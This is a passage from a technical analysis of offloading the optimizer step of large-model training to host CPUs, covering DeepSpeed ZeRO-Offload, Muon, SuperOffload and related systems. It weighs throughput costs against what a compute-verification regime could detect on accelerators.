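The estimate also depends on dividing the update among the hosts. If every host updated the whole model, as plain data parallelism would require, each would need about 26 seconds per step at the rate DeepSpeed measured for its largest model, more than four times as long as the gradients take.

### A single GPU and a sparse model

The model's size cancels out of this comparison too, because doubling the parameters doubles the gradient work, the traffic and the update work. The result depends on how many tokens the GPUs process before each update, relative to how many parameters each host has to update.

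A 100-billion-parameter model would not fit on one ordinary GPU, since the 16-bit weights alone take 200 GB, so the table below uses a 10-billion-parameter model for the single-GPU cases. It assumes the same speeds as before and DeepSpeed's measured 2.57 seconds for an update of that size. In the last column, the GPU adds up gradients over many small batches and sends the total to the host once.

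| | 100 billion parameters, 1,024 GPUs, 4 million tokens | 10 billion parameters, 1 GPU, 8,192 tokens | 10 billion parameters, 1 GPU, 524,288 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient time | 5.9 s | 1.2 s | 79 s |
| Transfers, both ways | 0.01 s | 1.25 s | 1.25 s |
| CPU update | 0.17 s | 2.6 s | 2.6 s |
| Added time, without overlap | 3% | 310% | 5% |

With the small batch, the GPU would sit idle for about three quarters of each step. With a batch 64 times larger, the overhead of offloading is about as small as it is on 1,024 GPUs. Large training runs already use large batches, so a verifier can't rule out offloading in them just because it is slow for a hobbyist with one GPU.

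At the same batch size, offloading Adam slows training more for a sparse model than for a dense one. If the same 1,024 GPUs trained a model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions on the same 4 million tokens, computing the gradients would take only 2.2 seconds, because each token uses 37 billion parameters. But the hosts would have to update all 671 billion, which would take at least 1.15 seconds. Including transfers, offloading would make the step about 57% longer. Quadrupling the batch would reduce that to 14%, so the operator of a sparse model can still offload Adam with a moderate slowdown, but only by using much larger batches than a dense model needs.

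### What stays on the accelerators

Offloading leaves most of the evidence of training on the accelerators. In the 100-billion-parameter run, these things still happen there:

- **Both passes.** The GPUs perform all 2.4 × 10¹⁸ gradient operations in each step, and they hold the activations that the backward pass needs.
- **Gradient averaging.** ZeRO-Offload averages on the GPUs, so that each one sends the host only its own part of the result. In a ring of 128 hosts, each GPU sends about 25 GB to other GPUs for this purpose.
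- **The arrival of changed weights.** Each GPU receives 195 MB of new weights from its host and then gets the rest of its 25 GB from other GPUs. In doing so, it sends about another 25 GB.

Offloading the optimizer doesn't change the traffic between GPUs. Each GPU still sends about 50 GB to its peers per step, compared with the 0.4 GB it exchanges with its host. Offloading does create new evidence, because each GPU sends averaged gradients to the host. But a verifier looking for heavy traffic on the host link could easily overlook it, since traffic in both directions combined averages about 65 MB per second over a six-second step, a fraction of one percent of the link's capacity.

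Of these signs, the changing weights are the closest substitute for the missing optimizer step, because they are its result. At six seconds per step, a GPU used for training would receive new weights about 14,000 times a day, while a chip serving a finished model would keep the same ones. A verifier would have to compare the whole set of weights, though, because many 16-bit weights stay the same from one step to the next when the updates are too small to change their rounded values.

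In reinforcement learning, some chips only generate answers for the model to learn from. They never run a backward pass, but they also receive new weights regularly. Frequent new weights are therefore good evidence that a chip is taking part in a training run, but not that it computes gradients itself.

### Muon and the cost of a heavier update

Everything so far assumes that the update takes little compute, which is true of Adam but not of Muon. A 2026 PyTorch post on DeepSpeed's support for Muon lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the large models trained with Muon.

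Muon keeps a running average of the gradient for each weight matrix. These averages usually have a few strong directions and many weak ones. Before applying the update, Muon makes all the directions about equally strong, a process called orthogonalization. It does this with the Newton–Schulz iteration, which repeatedly replaces a matrix X by

a · X + b · (XXᵀ)X + c · (XXᵀ)²X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. Developers typically run five rounds. For a matrix with n rows and m columns, where n is the smaller number, each round takes 4mn² + 2n³ operations, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version of the method. Five rounds take 20mn² + 10n³. Dividing by the mn parameters in the matrix gives 20n + 10n²/m operations per parameter, or 30n if the matrix is square.

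So k now grows with the model's width. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model has 80 layers and a width of 10,240, and that each layer has four square matrices and two that are four times as long as they are wide. Muon then needs an average of about 256,000 operations per parameter, roughly 17,000 times as many as Adam.

On the accelerators this still takes little time. The same formula, k / (6T), gives a share of about 1%, or 0.06 seconds per step. *Muon optimizer Newton-Schulz orthogonalized momentum*, a technical explainer, gives similar estimates of 0.7% for a small research model and 0.5% for one with 405 billion parameters.

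Measured overheads are often higher. NVIDIA trained Kimi K2, a sparse model, on 256 GB300 GPUs and found that Muon added 51 TFLOP/s per GPU to the 1,029 used for the model, or 5%. In *Spectral Allocation* (2026), Newton–Schulz took 8.8% of each training step for a model with a billion parameters on one GPU. *Gram Newton-Schulz* gives a range of 2% to 17% of total training time, depending on batch size, cluster size and how the developer divides the model. *DMuon* (2026) reports that straightforward versions of Muon on many GPUs can take more than twice as long as the forward and backward passes, partly because every GPU repeats the same orthogonalization.

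Moving this work to the host multiplies the time it takes by the ratio of the GPU's speed to the CPU's. Lian and colleagues give the GPU's peak speed as 60, 136 and 330 times the CPU's in three successive generations of NVIDIA systems. At a ratio of 330, if the update takes 1% as long as the gradients when both run on a GPU, moving it to the CPU would make it take 3.3 times as long as the gradients. With NVIDIA's figure of 5%, it would take about 16 times as long. In the worked example, where eight GPUs share a host, each host would perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per step. At 2.3 TFLOP/s that takes 87 seconds, compared with 5.9 seconds for the gradients.

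The first step of ZeRO-Offload's argument therefore fails for Muon. The update belongs on the CPU by ZeRO-Offload's test, because its computation doesn't grow with the batch, but it requires so much computation that the CPU could keep up only if the batch were enormous.

Better algorithms and hardware reduce the delay but don't eliminate it. The method in *Gram Newton-Schulz* iterates on a smaller square matrix and computes only half of each symmetric result, which would cut the 87 seconds to about 40. Khaled and colleagues orthogonalize blocks of each matrix separately and the whole matrix only at intervals, such as every fifth step, which saves both arithmetic and communication. Some recent server CPUs also have special units for multiplying 16-bit matrices. If a host sustained 50 TFLOP/s on them, the standard method would take 4 seconds, which would still make each step about two thirds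 longer. That is a large slowdown, but an operator could accept it, so a verifier should check which CPUs the hosts have before ruling out the use of CPUs for the optimizer step.

The way ZeRO divides the optimizer's work is another obstacle to offloading Muon. Muon's Newton–Schulz step needs a whole matrix on one device, but ZeRO gives each device a slice that may end in the middle of a matrix. This doesn't affect Adam, because it treats every weight separately. *fix(muon): support ZeRO-1/2 reduce scatter*, a 2026 change to DeepSpeed's code by wuqingliu and Ma, notes that optimizer offloading remains unsupported for Muon because the offloading path keeps only each device's own slice of the gradients. PyTorch's post lists CPU offloading for Muon as in progress, so this obstacle may be temporary.

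Even storing Muon's running average on the host slows training. The DeepSpeed contributor delock (2025) moved the average from the CPU to the GPU and cut the time per step from 1,500 to 910 milliseconds when fine-tuning a model with 3 billion parameters on two GPUs. Developers of large models instead assign each matrix to one "owner" GPU, which orthogonalizes it and shares the result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes doing this for a sparse model.

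An operator who wanted to keep the update off the accelerators would therefore probably go back to Adam and lose Muon's advantages. *DMuon* cites a result that Muon is about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, a common form of Adam, when developers choose the model size and amount of data to make the best use of their compute. Other reported gains are smaller. In PyTorch's post, Muon reached a given level of performance about 25% faster at 1.5 billion parameters. Both gains are much larger than the 3% delay in the worked example. For a developer who would otherwise use Muon, the main drawback of offloading may be the less efficient optimizer, which would not show up in a comparison of Adam on GPUs with Adam on CPUs.

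### Training runs with little optimizer state

Ordinary training runs often keep little optimizer state on each chip, so moving it to the host hides less from a verifier than one might expect.

In the 100-billion-parameter run, ZeRO would already have divided the gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs. Each GPU would hold 25 GB of weights and only about 1.4 GB of gradients and state, so offloading would reduce its total by about 5%. The saving from 16 bytes per parameter to 2 applies to a GPU that would otherwise hold everything. Checking the host's memory wouldn't help a verifier much either, because each host would receive about 11 GB, which wouldn't stand out in a server with hundreds of gigabytes.

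The optimizer state can be kept on a solid-state disk instead of in memory. Liu's *NVMe offload*, a guide to the training library Colossal-AI, explains how to store it there and read it in piece by piece while the CPU computes the update.

Some optimizers, including Muon, keep less state. In PyTorch's post, switching from Adam to Muon reduced peak memory by only 9%, from 34.5 to 31.4 GiB per GPU, when fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Khaled and colleagues describe SCALE, which goes further and keeps a running average only for the last layer. It has matched Adam on models with up to a billion parameters. DeepSpeed announced in December 2025 that developers can also store the master weights and other optimizer state at lower precision.

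Adapter fine-tuning reduces the optimizer state the most. The developer keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices alongside them, most often with a method called LoRA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter has two 4,096 by 16 matrices, with 1/128 as many parameters in total. At that ratio, the optimizer state for a model with 7 billion parameters would shrink from 84 GB to about 0.7 GB. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with Adam did not fit in GPU memory under plain data parallelism, but LoRA fine-tuning did.

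Adapters weaken the other signs of training too, whether or not the operator offloads anything. The GPUs average gradients only for the adapter, and only the adapter's weights change after each step, so gradient traffic and weight traffic both shrink by the same factor of 128. The GPUs still run both passes through the whole model, but the backward pass does about half its usual work because it computes no gradients for the fixed weights.

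## Throughput measured with CPUs attached over PCIe

By the estimates above, offloading Adam adds anywhere from 3% of a step's length to three times its length, depending mostly on how many tokens the GPUs process between updates. Measurements cover the large slowdowns much better than the small ones. Most come from researchers who want to train a large model on a single server without enough GPU memory, often with small batches. The largest test used 128 GPUs. The researchers were not asking how much offloading slows training for an operator with plenty of GPUs, which is what a verifier wants to know.

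### The 2021 results on V100 GPUs

The DeepSpeed team tested ZeRO-Offload on GPT-2-like models in 2021, using servers with 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs (32 GB of memory each), two Intel CPUs and 1.5 TB of host memory. With ZeRO-Offload, a model with 10 billion parameters ran at 40 TFLOP/s on one GPU. The largest model that PyTorch, the standard training library, could fit on the same GPU had 1.4 billion parameters and ran at 30 TFLOP/s.

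The two throughput figures come from different models, so they don't show that offloading made training faster. The test also gave the CPU very little work relative to the GPU, because each step covered 512 sequences. At GPT-2's usual 1,024 tokens per sequence, computing the gradients for the larger model would take about 13 minutes at 40 TFLOP/s. The CPU needs 2.57 seconds to update 10 billion parameters, which would barely affect throughput.

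The test on 16 GPUs is more informative because it used the same models with and without offloading. It compared ZeRO-Offload with ZeRO-2, which divides the gradients and optimizer state among the GPUs but keeps them in GPU memory. ZeRO-Offload was up to 1.11 times as fast. The DeepSpeed team attributes the speedup to larger micro-batches, the sets of examples that a GPU processes at once. Offloading frees memory for more examples, and the GPU works more efficiently on larger matrices.

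But adding GPUs also frees memory on each one. Under ZeRO-2, each GPU holds all the 16-bit weights of the 10-billion-parameter model (20 GB) and a share of the 140 GB of gradients and optimizer state. ZeRO-Offload removes that share, which leaves about 12 GB for activations and other data however many GPUs there are. The memory figures below are calculated from those sizes, and the last column gives the outcome of the test.

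| GPUs | Gradients and optimizer state per GPU, ZeRO-2 | Memory left over, ZeRO-2 | Faster system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.8 GB | 3.3 GB | ZeRO-Offload (ZeRO-2 ran out of memory) |
| 32 | 4.4 GB | 7.6 GB | ZeRO-Offload, slightly |
| 64 | 2.2 GB | 9.8 GB | ZeRO-2 |
| 128 | 1.1 GB | 10.9 GB | ZeRO-2 |

At 64 and 128 GPUs, both systems could use similar batch sizes, and only ZeRO-Offload had to send data between GPUs and CPUs. The DeepSpeed team doesn't quantify the throughput gap in its text, but it was probably small. If each GPU processed one micro-batch of 10 sequences, the team's usual setting for this model, at 30 TFLOP/s, computing the gradients would take about 20 seconds. With 64 GPUs in four servers, each server would update 2.5 billion parameters in about 0.6 seconds, adding 3%, plus the time for any transfers that don't overlap with other work.

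So the early gains show only that offloading was worth the overhead for people who were short of GPU memory. An operator with hundreds of GPUs has little performance reason to offload Adam, and a verifier who finds one doing so could reasonably ask why. One good answer would be that it trains on very long sequences, whose activations can fill whatever memory is available.

### How fast CPUs and GPUs update weights

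The 2.57 seconds for 10 billion parameters depended on DeepSpeed's code, which uses the CPU's vector instructions and many threads. It also copies finished weights to the GPU while the CPU works on the next ones. On the same job, PyTorch's ordinary CPU version of Adam took 14.76 seconds, and a GPU took 1.00 second. A verifier who used PyTorch's CPU version to estimate the delay would get a figure nearly six times as long as DeepSpeed's.

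In 2021 the GPU was therefore only 2.6 times as fast as the CPU at this task. The gap has since grown much wider. In *Deep Optimizer States*, Maurya, Ye and colleagues (2024) used a server with four H100s and two 48-core Intel CPUs. The GPUs could update about 100 billion parameters per second and the CPUs about 8 billion. Copying the new weights to the GPUs ran at 12 billion per second. Because the software alternated between updating and copying, the combined rate was about 4.8 billion, or a twentieth of the GPUs' speed.

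*FORGE* (2026) gives a more recent figure for GPUs. On one H200, the H100's successor, the optimizer phase for a model with 8 billion parameters takes 46 milliseconds of a 402-millisecond step, or about 170 billion parameters per second. The test keeps everything in 16 bits, however, which reduces the data to be moved. *FORGE*'s proposed fused optimizer cuts the separate phase to 4.5 milliseconds, around 1% of the step. A test that looked for a distinct optimizer phase on the accelerator could therefore fail to find one even when the operator offloads nothing.

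CPU speeds vary between servers too. *ZenFlow* (Lan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that updating the 7 billion parameters of Llama 2 took 4.6 seconds on a server with four A100s and 128 CPU threads. That is about 1.5 billion parameters per second, less than a fifth of the rate on the H100 server. In the earlier example with 1,024 GPUs, each host has to update 780 million parameters for every 5.9 seconds of gradient computation. The update would take between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds at these two speeds, so the estimated slowdown of 3% is better read as a range of roughly 2% to 9%.

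### Delayed parameter update

Even fast CPU code leaves the GPU idle while it runs. The DeepSpeed team's remedy was delayed parameter update, which in its tests worked as follows:

1. For the first 40 steps, training runs normally, because gradients change quickly at the start and a delay could make training unstable.
2. At step 41, the GPU computes gradients and sends them to the host, but the CPU doesn't apply them yet.
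3. At step 42, the GPU processes a new batch with the same weights it used at step 41. Meanwhile the CPU applies the gradients from step 41.
4. At step 43, the GPU uses the weights from that update, while the CPU applies the gradients from step 42.

From then on, every batch runs on weights that lack only the latest gradients. With a micro-batch of 8, the delay raised throughput by a factor of 1.12 to 1.59, depending on the model. Training without the delay therefore lost at least 11% to 37% of its time. The whole update still runs on the CPU, so none of the speedup comes from moving work back to the accelerator.

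The delay changes the training itself, and the DeepSpeed team checked whether it did any harm. In a GPT-2 run of 100,000 steps, the error fell slightly more slowly than in the ordinary run between about steps 2,000 and 5,000, then matched it. The team also fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 336 million parameters, for a reading-comprehension test, and its final score was 92.8 both with and without the delay. Both models are tiny by current standards, so these checks are weak evidence about how the delay would affect a frontier model.

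Delaying the update can hide all of the time it takes only if the CPU finishes before the GPU does. On the A100 server that Lan and colleagues used, the GPUs took about 2 seconds for the forward and backward passes, and the CPU took 4.6 seconds for the update. Even with a delay of one step, each step would take at least 4.6 seconds.

In a declared run, a verifier who recomputes updates has to know about the delay. The weights for step 43 come from the gradients of step 41. If the verifier applied the gradients of step 42 instead, they would get different weights, and an honest operator would appear to have lied.

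### Small batches and slow transfers

*Bandwidth Characterization of DeepSpeed on Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Hanindhito, Patel and John, 2024) reports an independent test on a Dell server with four A100s and PCIe 4.0 links. A model with 1.4 billion parameters took 0.404 seconds per step with ZeRO-2 and 1.22 seconds, three times as long, when the optimizer ran on the CPUs.

The small batch is a more likely reason for the slowdown than the one Hanindhito and colleagues give, that the model was too small to justify offloading. The model's size roughly cancels out of the comparison. Each GPU processed 16 sequences of 256 tokens, so the CPUs had to update the whole model after only 16,384 tokens. If the extra 0.8 seconds stayed the same, a batch 32 times as large would reduce the slowdown to about 6%.

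Existing software does not always scale that well. *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2024), an earlier study led by Maurya, timed each part of an offloaded step for a model with 13 billion parameters, with two micro-batches per update. On one GPU, the first backward pass took 1.0 second, the second took 11.2 seconds, and the update took 4.6 seconds. During the second backward pass, the GPU sent its accumulated gradients to the host at only 8 GB per second, over a link that can carry 55 GB per second. The GPU had to wait because the software copied the 16-bit gradients into ordinary host memory before converting them to 32 bits there.

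That delay lasted more than twice as long as the update itself, and better software can remove most of it. Measurements made with DeepSpeed therefore include delays that the hardware doesn't cause, so a verifier shouldn't treat those measurements as the minimum slowdown from offloading.

The problem still existed in October 2026. Yao, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* that ZeRO-Offload kept the GPU busy 63% of the time when training GPT-2, compared with over 80% without offloading. If the GPU did the same work in both cases, each step took at least a quarter longer with offloading.

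Offloading to solid-state disks is much slower still. When Hanindhito and colleagues trained a model with 11.4 billion parameters, the four GPUs together reached 191 TFLOP/s with the optimizer state in host memory and 38 TFLOP/s with it on two disks. A smaller model that fit entirely on the GPUs ran at 524 TFLOP/s. *GreedySnake* (2025), which describes a faster system for training from disks, cites a finding that the overhead of the optimizer step can reach 80% for GPT-2. It describes larger batches as the common remedy.

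Hanindhito and colleagues also measured traffic inside the server. With the 11.4-billion-parameter model offloaded to host memory, the links between GPUs and CPUs carried an average of 16 GB per second in total, and host memory traffic averaged 73 GB per second. For the largest model that ZeRO-2 could fit without offloading, the links carried 1 GB per second and host memory traffic was 2 GB per second. A monitor on the host link would almost certainly detect this difference. In the 1,024-GPU example, by contrast, each GPU's link to its host averages only about 65 MB per second. Large batches reduce both the slowdown and the traffic, so offloading is hardest to detect in the runs it slows least.

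### How newer systems gain speed

Several groups have since made offloaded training faster, some by transferring data more efficiently and others by moving part of the optimizer step back to the GPU, which is the attested chip.

Yao and colleagues took the first approach. Normally the GPU has to wait for weights to be copied into its own memory. Their system lets the GPU read some layers' weights directly from host memory while it copies the others. The CPU still updates the weights.

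*Deep Optimizer States* divides the optimizer step between the CPU and the GPU. Maurya and colleagues split the parameters into subgroups of 100 million and found that, on their H100 server, having the GPU update every other subgroup worked best. The optimizer state is kept in host memory. While the CPU updates one subgroup, the GPU fetches the 32-bit weights and averages for the next, updates them and sends them back. Moving every subgroup this way would create too much PCIe traffic, because each parameter requires transferring 12 bytes in each direction.

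For a model with 20 billion parameters, this raised throughput from about 30 to 75 TFLOP/s. Half of the optimizer step then runs on the accelerators, although they hold only a small part of the optimizer state at any moment. But Maurya and colleagues credit most of the gain, a factor of 1.9, to faster gradient transfers, and that part doesn't depend on where the update runs. The GPU converts the gradients to 32 bits before sending them, which avoids the slow conversion on the host.

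ZenFlow, now part of DeepSpeed, leaves far less of the update on the GPU. Lan and colleagues designed it after finding that ZeRO-Offload lengthened a Llama 2 7B training step from 0.5 to 7 seconds on four A100s. They also found that a few columns of each weight matrix have much larger gradients than the rest, and that these columns stay mostly the same from step to step. By default, the GPU updates the 1% of columns with the largest gradients at every step. The CPU adds up the remaining gradients for four steps, then applies them while the GPU keeps working. Four rounds of GPU computation take about 8.2 seconds, long enough for the CPU to finish its 4.6-second update and send back the weights.

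ZenFlow brought the average step for the same Llama model down to 1.3 seconds. If that test used the same settings as the one that gave 0.5 seconds without offloading, training still took more than twice as long as on GPUs alone. Accuracy on standard language tests stayed close to ZeRO-Offload's, but dropped when the CPU applied its gradients only every 16 steps.

Under ZenFlow, a verifier would find an optimizer running on the accelerator at every step, but only for 1% of the parameters. The other 99% change once every four steps. Comparing the weights after a single step might show almost no change, so a longer interval would be safer.

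Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *OOM*, tested a sparse model with 35 billion parameters on four H100s. Their system keeps both weights and optimizer state in host memory and sends each layer's weights to the GPUs when needed. With batches of about 131,000 tokens, a step took 8.48 seconds. Keeping and updating the experts of 23 of the model's 40 layers on the GPUs cut this to 5.02 seconds. In profiled steps, the GPUs computed for 3.9 seconds under both arrangements, so with everything on the host they waited for more than half of each step, partly for weights rather than for the optimizer.

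The table compares these methods' speed-ups. The baselines differ, and all of them already use offloading, so the speed-ups don't show how close any method comes to training on GPUs alone.

| Method | GPUs | Speed-up over an offloading baseline | Part of the update on the GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed parameter update (DeepSpeed) | V100 | 1.12 to 1.59 | None |
| Direct reading of host memory (Yao and colleagues) | V100, A100 | 1.32 on average, up to 1.68 | None |
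| Alternating subgroups (Maurya and colleagues) | H100 | 2 to 2.5 | About half |
| ZenFlow (Lan and colleagues) | A100, H100 | 4.3 on average | 1% of parameters, at every step |
| Experts kept on the GPU (Yang and colleagues) | H100 | 1.69 | The experts in 23 of 40 layers |

A larger batch can help as much as returning part of the update to the GPU. When Yang and colleagues quadrupled the batch to about 524,000 tokens, their fastest arrangement left all the optimizer state and every update on the host. A step took 12.2 seconds, or 43,000 tokens per second. That is nearly three times the rate of the smaller batch with everything on the host, and well above the 26,000 tokens per second that the smaller batch reached with 23 layers' experts on the GPUs. The two arrangements also divide the experts' work among the GPUs differently, so the batch doesn't explain the whole gain, but the result fits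 the earlier estimate that a sparse model can tolerate offloading if its batches are large enough.

An operator can also store optimizer state on the host without running the optimizer there. *LACCO* (2026) describes a training method that needs two sets of weights and optimizer state. Moving whichever optimizer state was inactive to host memory had almost no effect on throughput for a half-billion-parameter model on A100s. Low accelerator memory use is therefore poor evidence that the optimizer step runs elsewhere.

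Moving the forward and backward passes to the CPU slows training far more than moving the optimizer step. Yang and colleagues compared their system with one that computes a sparse model's experts on the host, using a recent Intel CPU with special units for matrix multiplication. The CPU-based system processed about 660 to 800 tokens per second with batches of 16 to 128 sequences, and their own system was 26 to 60 times as fast. The experts' computation took up 70% of the slower system's step, and the optimizer update only 4%. An operator can tolerate moving the optimizer step off the accelerators, but moving the gradient computation as well would give up nearly all the speed they provide.

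## Throughput measured on packages that join a CPU and a GPU

In the servers described so far, several GPUs share the same CPUs and reach them over PCIe links. A superchip puts a CPU and a GPU in one package and joins them with a much faster link. NVIDIA's GH200 combines a Hopper GPU, the same generation as the H100, with an Arm-based CPU called Grace. In 2025 Lian and colleagues built SuperOffload for this chip and found that training with most of the optimizer step on the CPU was faster than training on the GPU alone. The GPU-only runs in those tests were short of memory, so an operator with plenty of GPUs probably wouldn't see the same gain. But the hardware greatly reduces the time that offloading adds, including for sparse models.

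### What the faster link changes

Lian and colleagues compare the GH200 with the A100 servers that Meta used to train its LLaMA models.

| | A100 server | GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU link, both directions | 64 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| CPU memory speed | 150 GB/s | 500 GB/s |
| CPU arithmetic | 2.3 TFLOP/s | 3.0 TFLOP/s |
| GPU arithmetic | 312 TFLOP/s | 990 TFLOP/s |
| GPU arithmetic relative to CPU | 136 times | 330 times |

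The link between CPU and GPU is 14 times as fast, but the gap in their arithmetic speed has more than doubled, to 330 times. That gap is a good guide to how much slower a CPU would run Muon, but it overstates the slowdown for Adam, which spends most of its time moving numbers in and out of memory. Hopper's memory runs at 4,000 GB per second, so its advantage over Grace for Adam is closer to 8 times. Each Grace CPU also serves only one GPU, while the A100 server has two CPUs for eight GPUs.

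With SuperOffload's code, Grace updated 8 billion parameters in 0.608 seconds, or about 13 billion per second. In the tests by Maurya and colleagues, two 48-core Intel CPUs serving four GPUs updated about 8 billion per second. At 28 bytes of memory traffic per parameter, Grace's rate requires about 370 GB per second, three quarters of the memory's peak speed, so better code could not make the update much faster.

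Grace can update parameters fast enough to keep up with the GPU even when batches are small. The backward pass takes about four operations per parameter per token. With 8,192 tokens per step, a GPU running at 240 TFLOP/s produces gradients for about 7 billion parameters per second, roughly half the number Grace can update in that time. The CPU could finish soon after the backward pass does if the software runs both at once.

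### Why the GPU sat idle

Lian and colleagues ran ZeRO-Offload on the GH200 with the largest model it could fit and the largest batch that didn't run out of memory. It left the GPU idle for 40% to 50% of each training step.

Most of the waiting comes from two safety checks that need every gradient. One is gradient clipping, which scales all the gradients down if their combined size exceeds a limit. The other tests for infinite or undefined values, which can appear when a 16-bit number overflows. The CPU can't start updating the weights until the backward pass and both checks are finished, and the GPU can't start the next forward pass until all the new weights have come back.

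The order of the layers adds a further delay. The backward pass ends with the model's first layer, and the next forward pass begins with it. The last gradients to reach the CPU are therefore for the weights the GPU uses first, and the GPU has no other work until the updated weights arrive.

### How SuperOffload keeps the GPU busy

SuperOffload sends gradients and weights in buckets, which are groups of numbers that cross the link together, so that one bucket can travel while the GPU computes the next. ZeRO-Offload does this too, but bucket size matters more on a superchip. With small transfers, the GH200's link can drop to 50 GB per second, no better than PCIe. Lian and colleagues found that the link reaches full speed with transfers of about 64 MB, so SuperOffload uses buckets of that size.

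The CPU then starts updating before the safety checks are finished. This is the most important change, and it works because the checks rarely find anything once training has settled down. The procedure, which Lian and colleagues call speculation-then-validation, has four steps:

1. As each bucket of gradients arrives, the CPU updates the corresponding weights without waiting for the rest.
2. The GPU begins the next forward pass with the new weights.
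3. Meanwhile, a background process on the CPU checks all the gradients.
4. After the forward pass, the GPU reads the result. If the gradients were too large, the CPU reverses the update and repeats it with clipped gradients. If any were infinite or undefined, the software skips that training step.

In a test with a 175-billion-parameter model on 16 superchips, rollbacks were frequent in the first 1,000 steps. The next 79,000 steps had only 93 rollbacks, which took about two seconds each and added less than 200 seconds in total.

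The weights that the software keeps are the ones ordinary training would have produced, so a verifier who recomputes updates doesn't have to allow for an extra step of delay, as they would with delayed parameter update. However, weights copied off the GPU at the wrong moment could be a version that the software is about to discard. A mismatch early in training would therefore be weak evidence of a false declaration unless it persisted in later copies.

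SuperOffload also includes a version of Adam written for Grace, because DeepSpeed's version relied on vector instructions that Arm processors lack. The new code handles many weights per instruction and fetches data before it is needed. On Grace, PyTorch's ordinary CPU Adam took 1.83 seconds to update 8 billion parameters, DeepSpeed's took 0.77 seconds, and SuperOffload's took 0.61 seconds.

Lian and colleagues enabled the techniques one at a time while training a 5-billion-parameter model on one superchip. The last column is calculated from their throughput figures.

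| Techniques in use | Throughput | Step time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 TFLOP/s | 100% |
| Adam for Grace | 128 TFLOP/s | 91% |
| Also converting numbers between 16 and 32 bits on the GPU | 144 TFLOP/s | 80% |
| Also updating before the checks finish | 209 TFLOP/s | 56% |
| Also updating the last few buckets on the GPU | 239 TFLOP/s | 49% |

Starting the update early accounts for nearly half the time saved. The exact shares depend on the order of the rows, because a faster Adam would save less if the GPU were already busy while the CPU worked.

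The bottom row matters to a verifier because SuperOffload, at its fastest, leaves a small working optimizer on the GPU. It keeps the optimizer state for the last few buckets, which hold the layers the GPU uses first, in GPU memory and updates those weights there. It searches for the number of buckets that gives the best speed, which varies with the model and the batch. Moving this part of the optimizer to the CPU as well would have reduced throughput from 239 to 209 TFLOP/s, or by 12%.

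That 12% loss is not a dependable deterrent. The wait for the last buckets should take about the same time however many tokens the GPU has processed, so a batch 32 times as large should reduce the loss to less than half a percent. A test for leftover optimizer work on the accelerator might catch someone using SuperOffload with its usual settings, but a chip that shows no such work could still be training.

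### Comparisons with training on GPUs alone

On one superchip with batches of eight sequences, SuperOffload averaged twice the throughput of ZeRO-Offload and peaked at 2.5 times. It was also up to 67% faster than PyTorch running entirely on the GPU. Lian and colleagues present this as a challenge to the conventional view that offloading slows training.

They give two reasons for the gain over PyTorch: the GPU no longer has to run the optimizer, and it has more memory for activations. The first can explain very little of the gain. The largest model PyTorch could fit on the GH200's 96 GB GPU had 3.5 billion parameters, and Hopper's memory is fast enough to run Adam on it in about 0.025 seconds. Computing the gradients for eight sequences of 1,024 tokens (an assumed length) would take about 0.7 seconds at 240 TFLOP/s. Even if the optimizer step took no time, training would be only 3% or 4% faster.

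Memory explains much more of the difference in throughput. A 3.5-billion-parameter model needs 56 GB at 16 bytes per parameter, which leaves 40 GB for activations and everything else. When a batch didn't fit, Lian and colleagues either split it into smaller pieces or recomputed activations, and reported the faster result. Recomputation adds a third to the arithmetic, and they say it reduces throughput by about a third. Avoiding recomputation would therefore raise throughput by 33% to 50%.

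The tests on more superchips fit this explanation. They used batches of 16 sequences on four superchips and 128 on sixteen. SuperOffload's largest gains were 83% over Megatron (NVIDIA's system for splitting a model's layers across GPUs), 46% over ZeRO-2 and 37% over ZeRO-3, which divides the weights among the GPUs as well as the gradients and optimizer state. ZeRO-3 is the fairest comparison because SuperOffload divides the model in the same way, and a 37% gain is about what avoiding recomputation would give.

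As in the V100 tests, this advantage should mostly disappear when the operator has enough GPUs. The tests do show that a superchip can run most of Adam on its CPU without delaying the GPU, and Lian and colleagues measured almost no remaining idle time.

Throughput depended more on the choice of software than on whether the optimizer ran on the CPU. On the same superchip, PyTorch's offloading option stayed below 15 TFLOP/s. ZeRO-Infinity, an extension of ZeRO-Offload that can also move the weights, stayed below 50 TFLOP/s.

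SuperOffload can also run at high efficiency when each step contains enough work. Lian and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on eight superchips with sequences of up to a million tokens, and reached 55% of the GPUs' peak speed. In a step on one million-token sequence, each Grace CPU would need about 0.12 seconds to update its share of the weights, while the GPUs would need at least 18 seconds to compute the gradients. In practice the GPUs would take much longer, because comparing every token with the others adds a lot of computation at that length.

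All of these tests are far smaller than a frontier training run. Sixteen superchips at 239 TFLOP/s each would need about 83 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Rollbacks remained rare in the 175-billion-parameter test, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when thousands of superchips have to stay synchronized.

### What a larger run might lose

The earlier examples with 1,024 GPUs assumed batches of 4 million tokens and GPUs running at 400 TFLOP/s. Replacing the servers with 1,024 GH200s gives each GPU its own CPU, so each CPU updates only 1/1,024 of the model. The rough estimates below use Grace's measured speed for Adam, include time for 32-bit transfers, and assume no overlap between GPU and CPU work.

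| | Added time, PCIe servers | Added time, GH200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model, 100 billion parameters | 3% | 0.2% |
| Sparse model with DeepSeek-V3's proportions | 57% | 3% |

For the dense model, each CPU would update about 98 million parameters in 7 milliseconds, and the transfers would add another 2 milliseconds. The change matters most for the sparse model, whose operator would no longer need unusually large batches.

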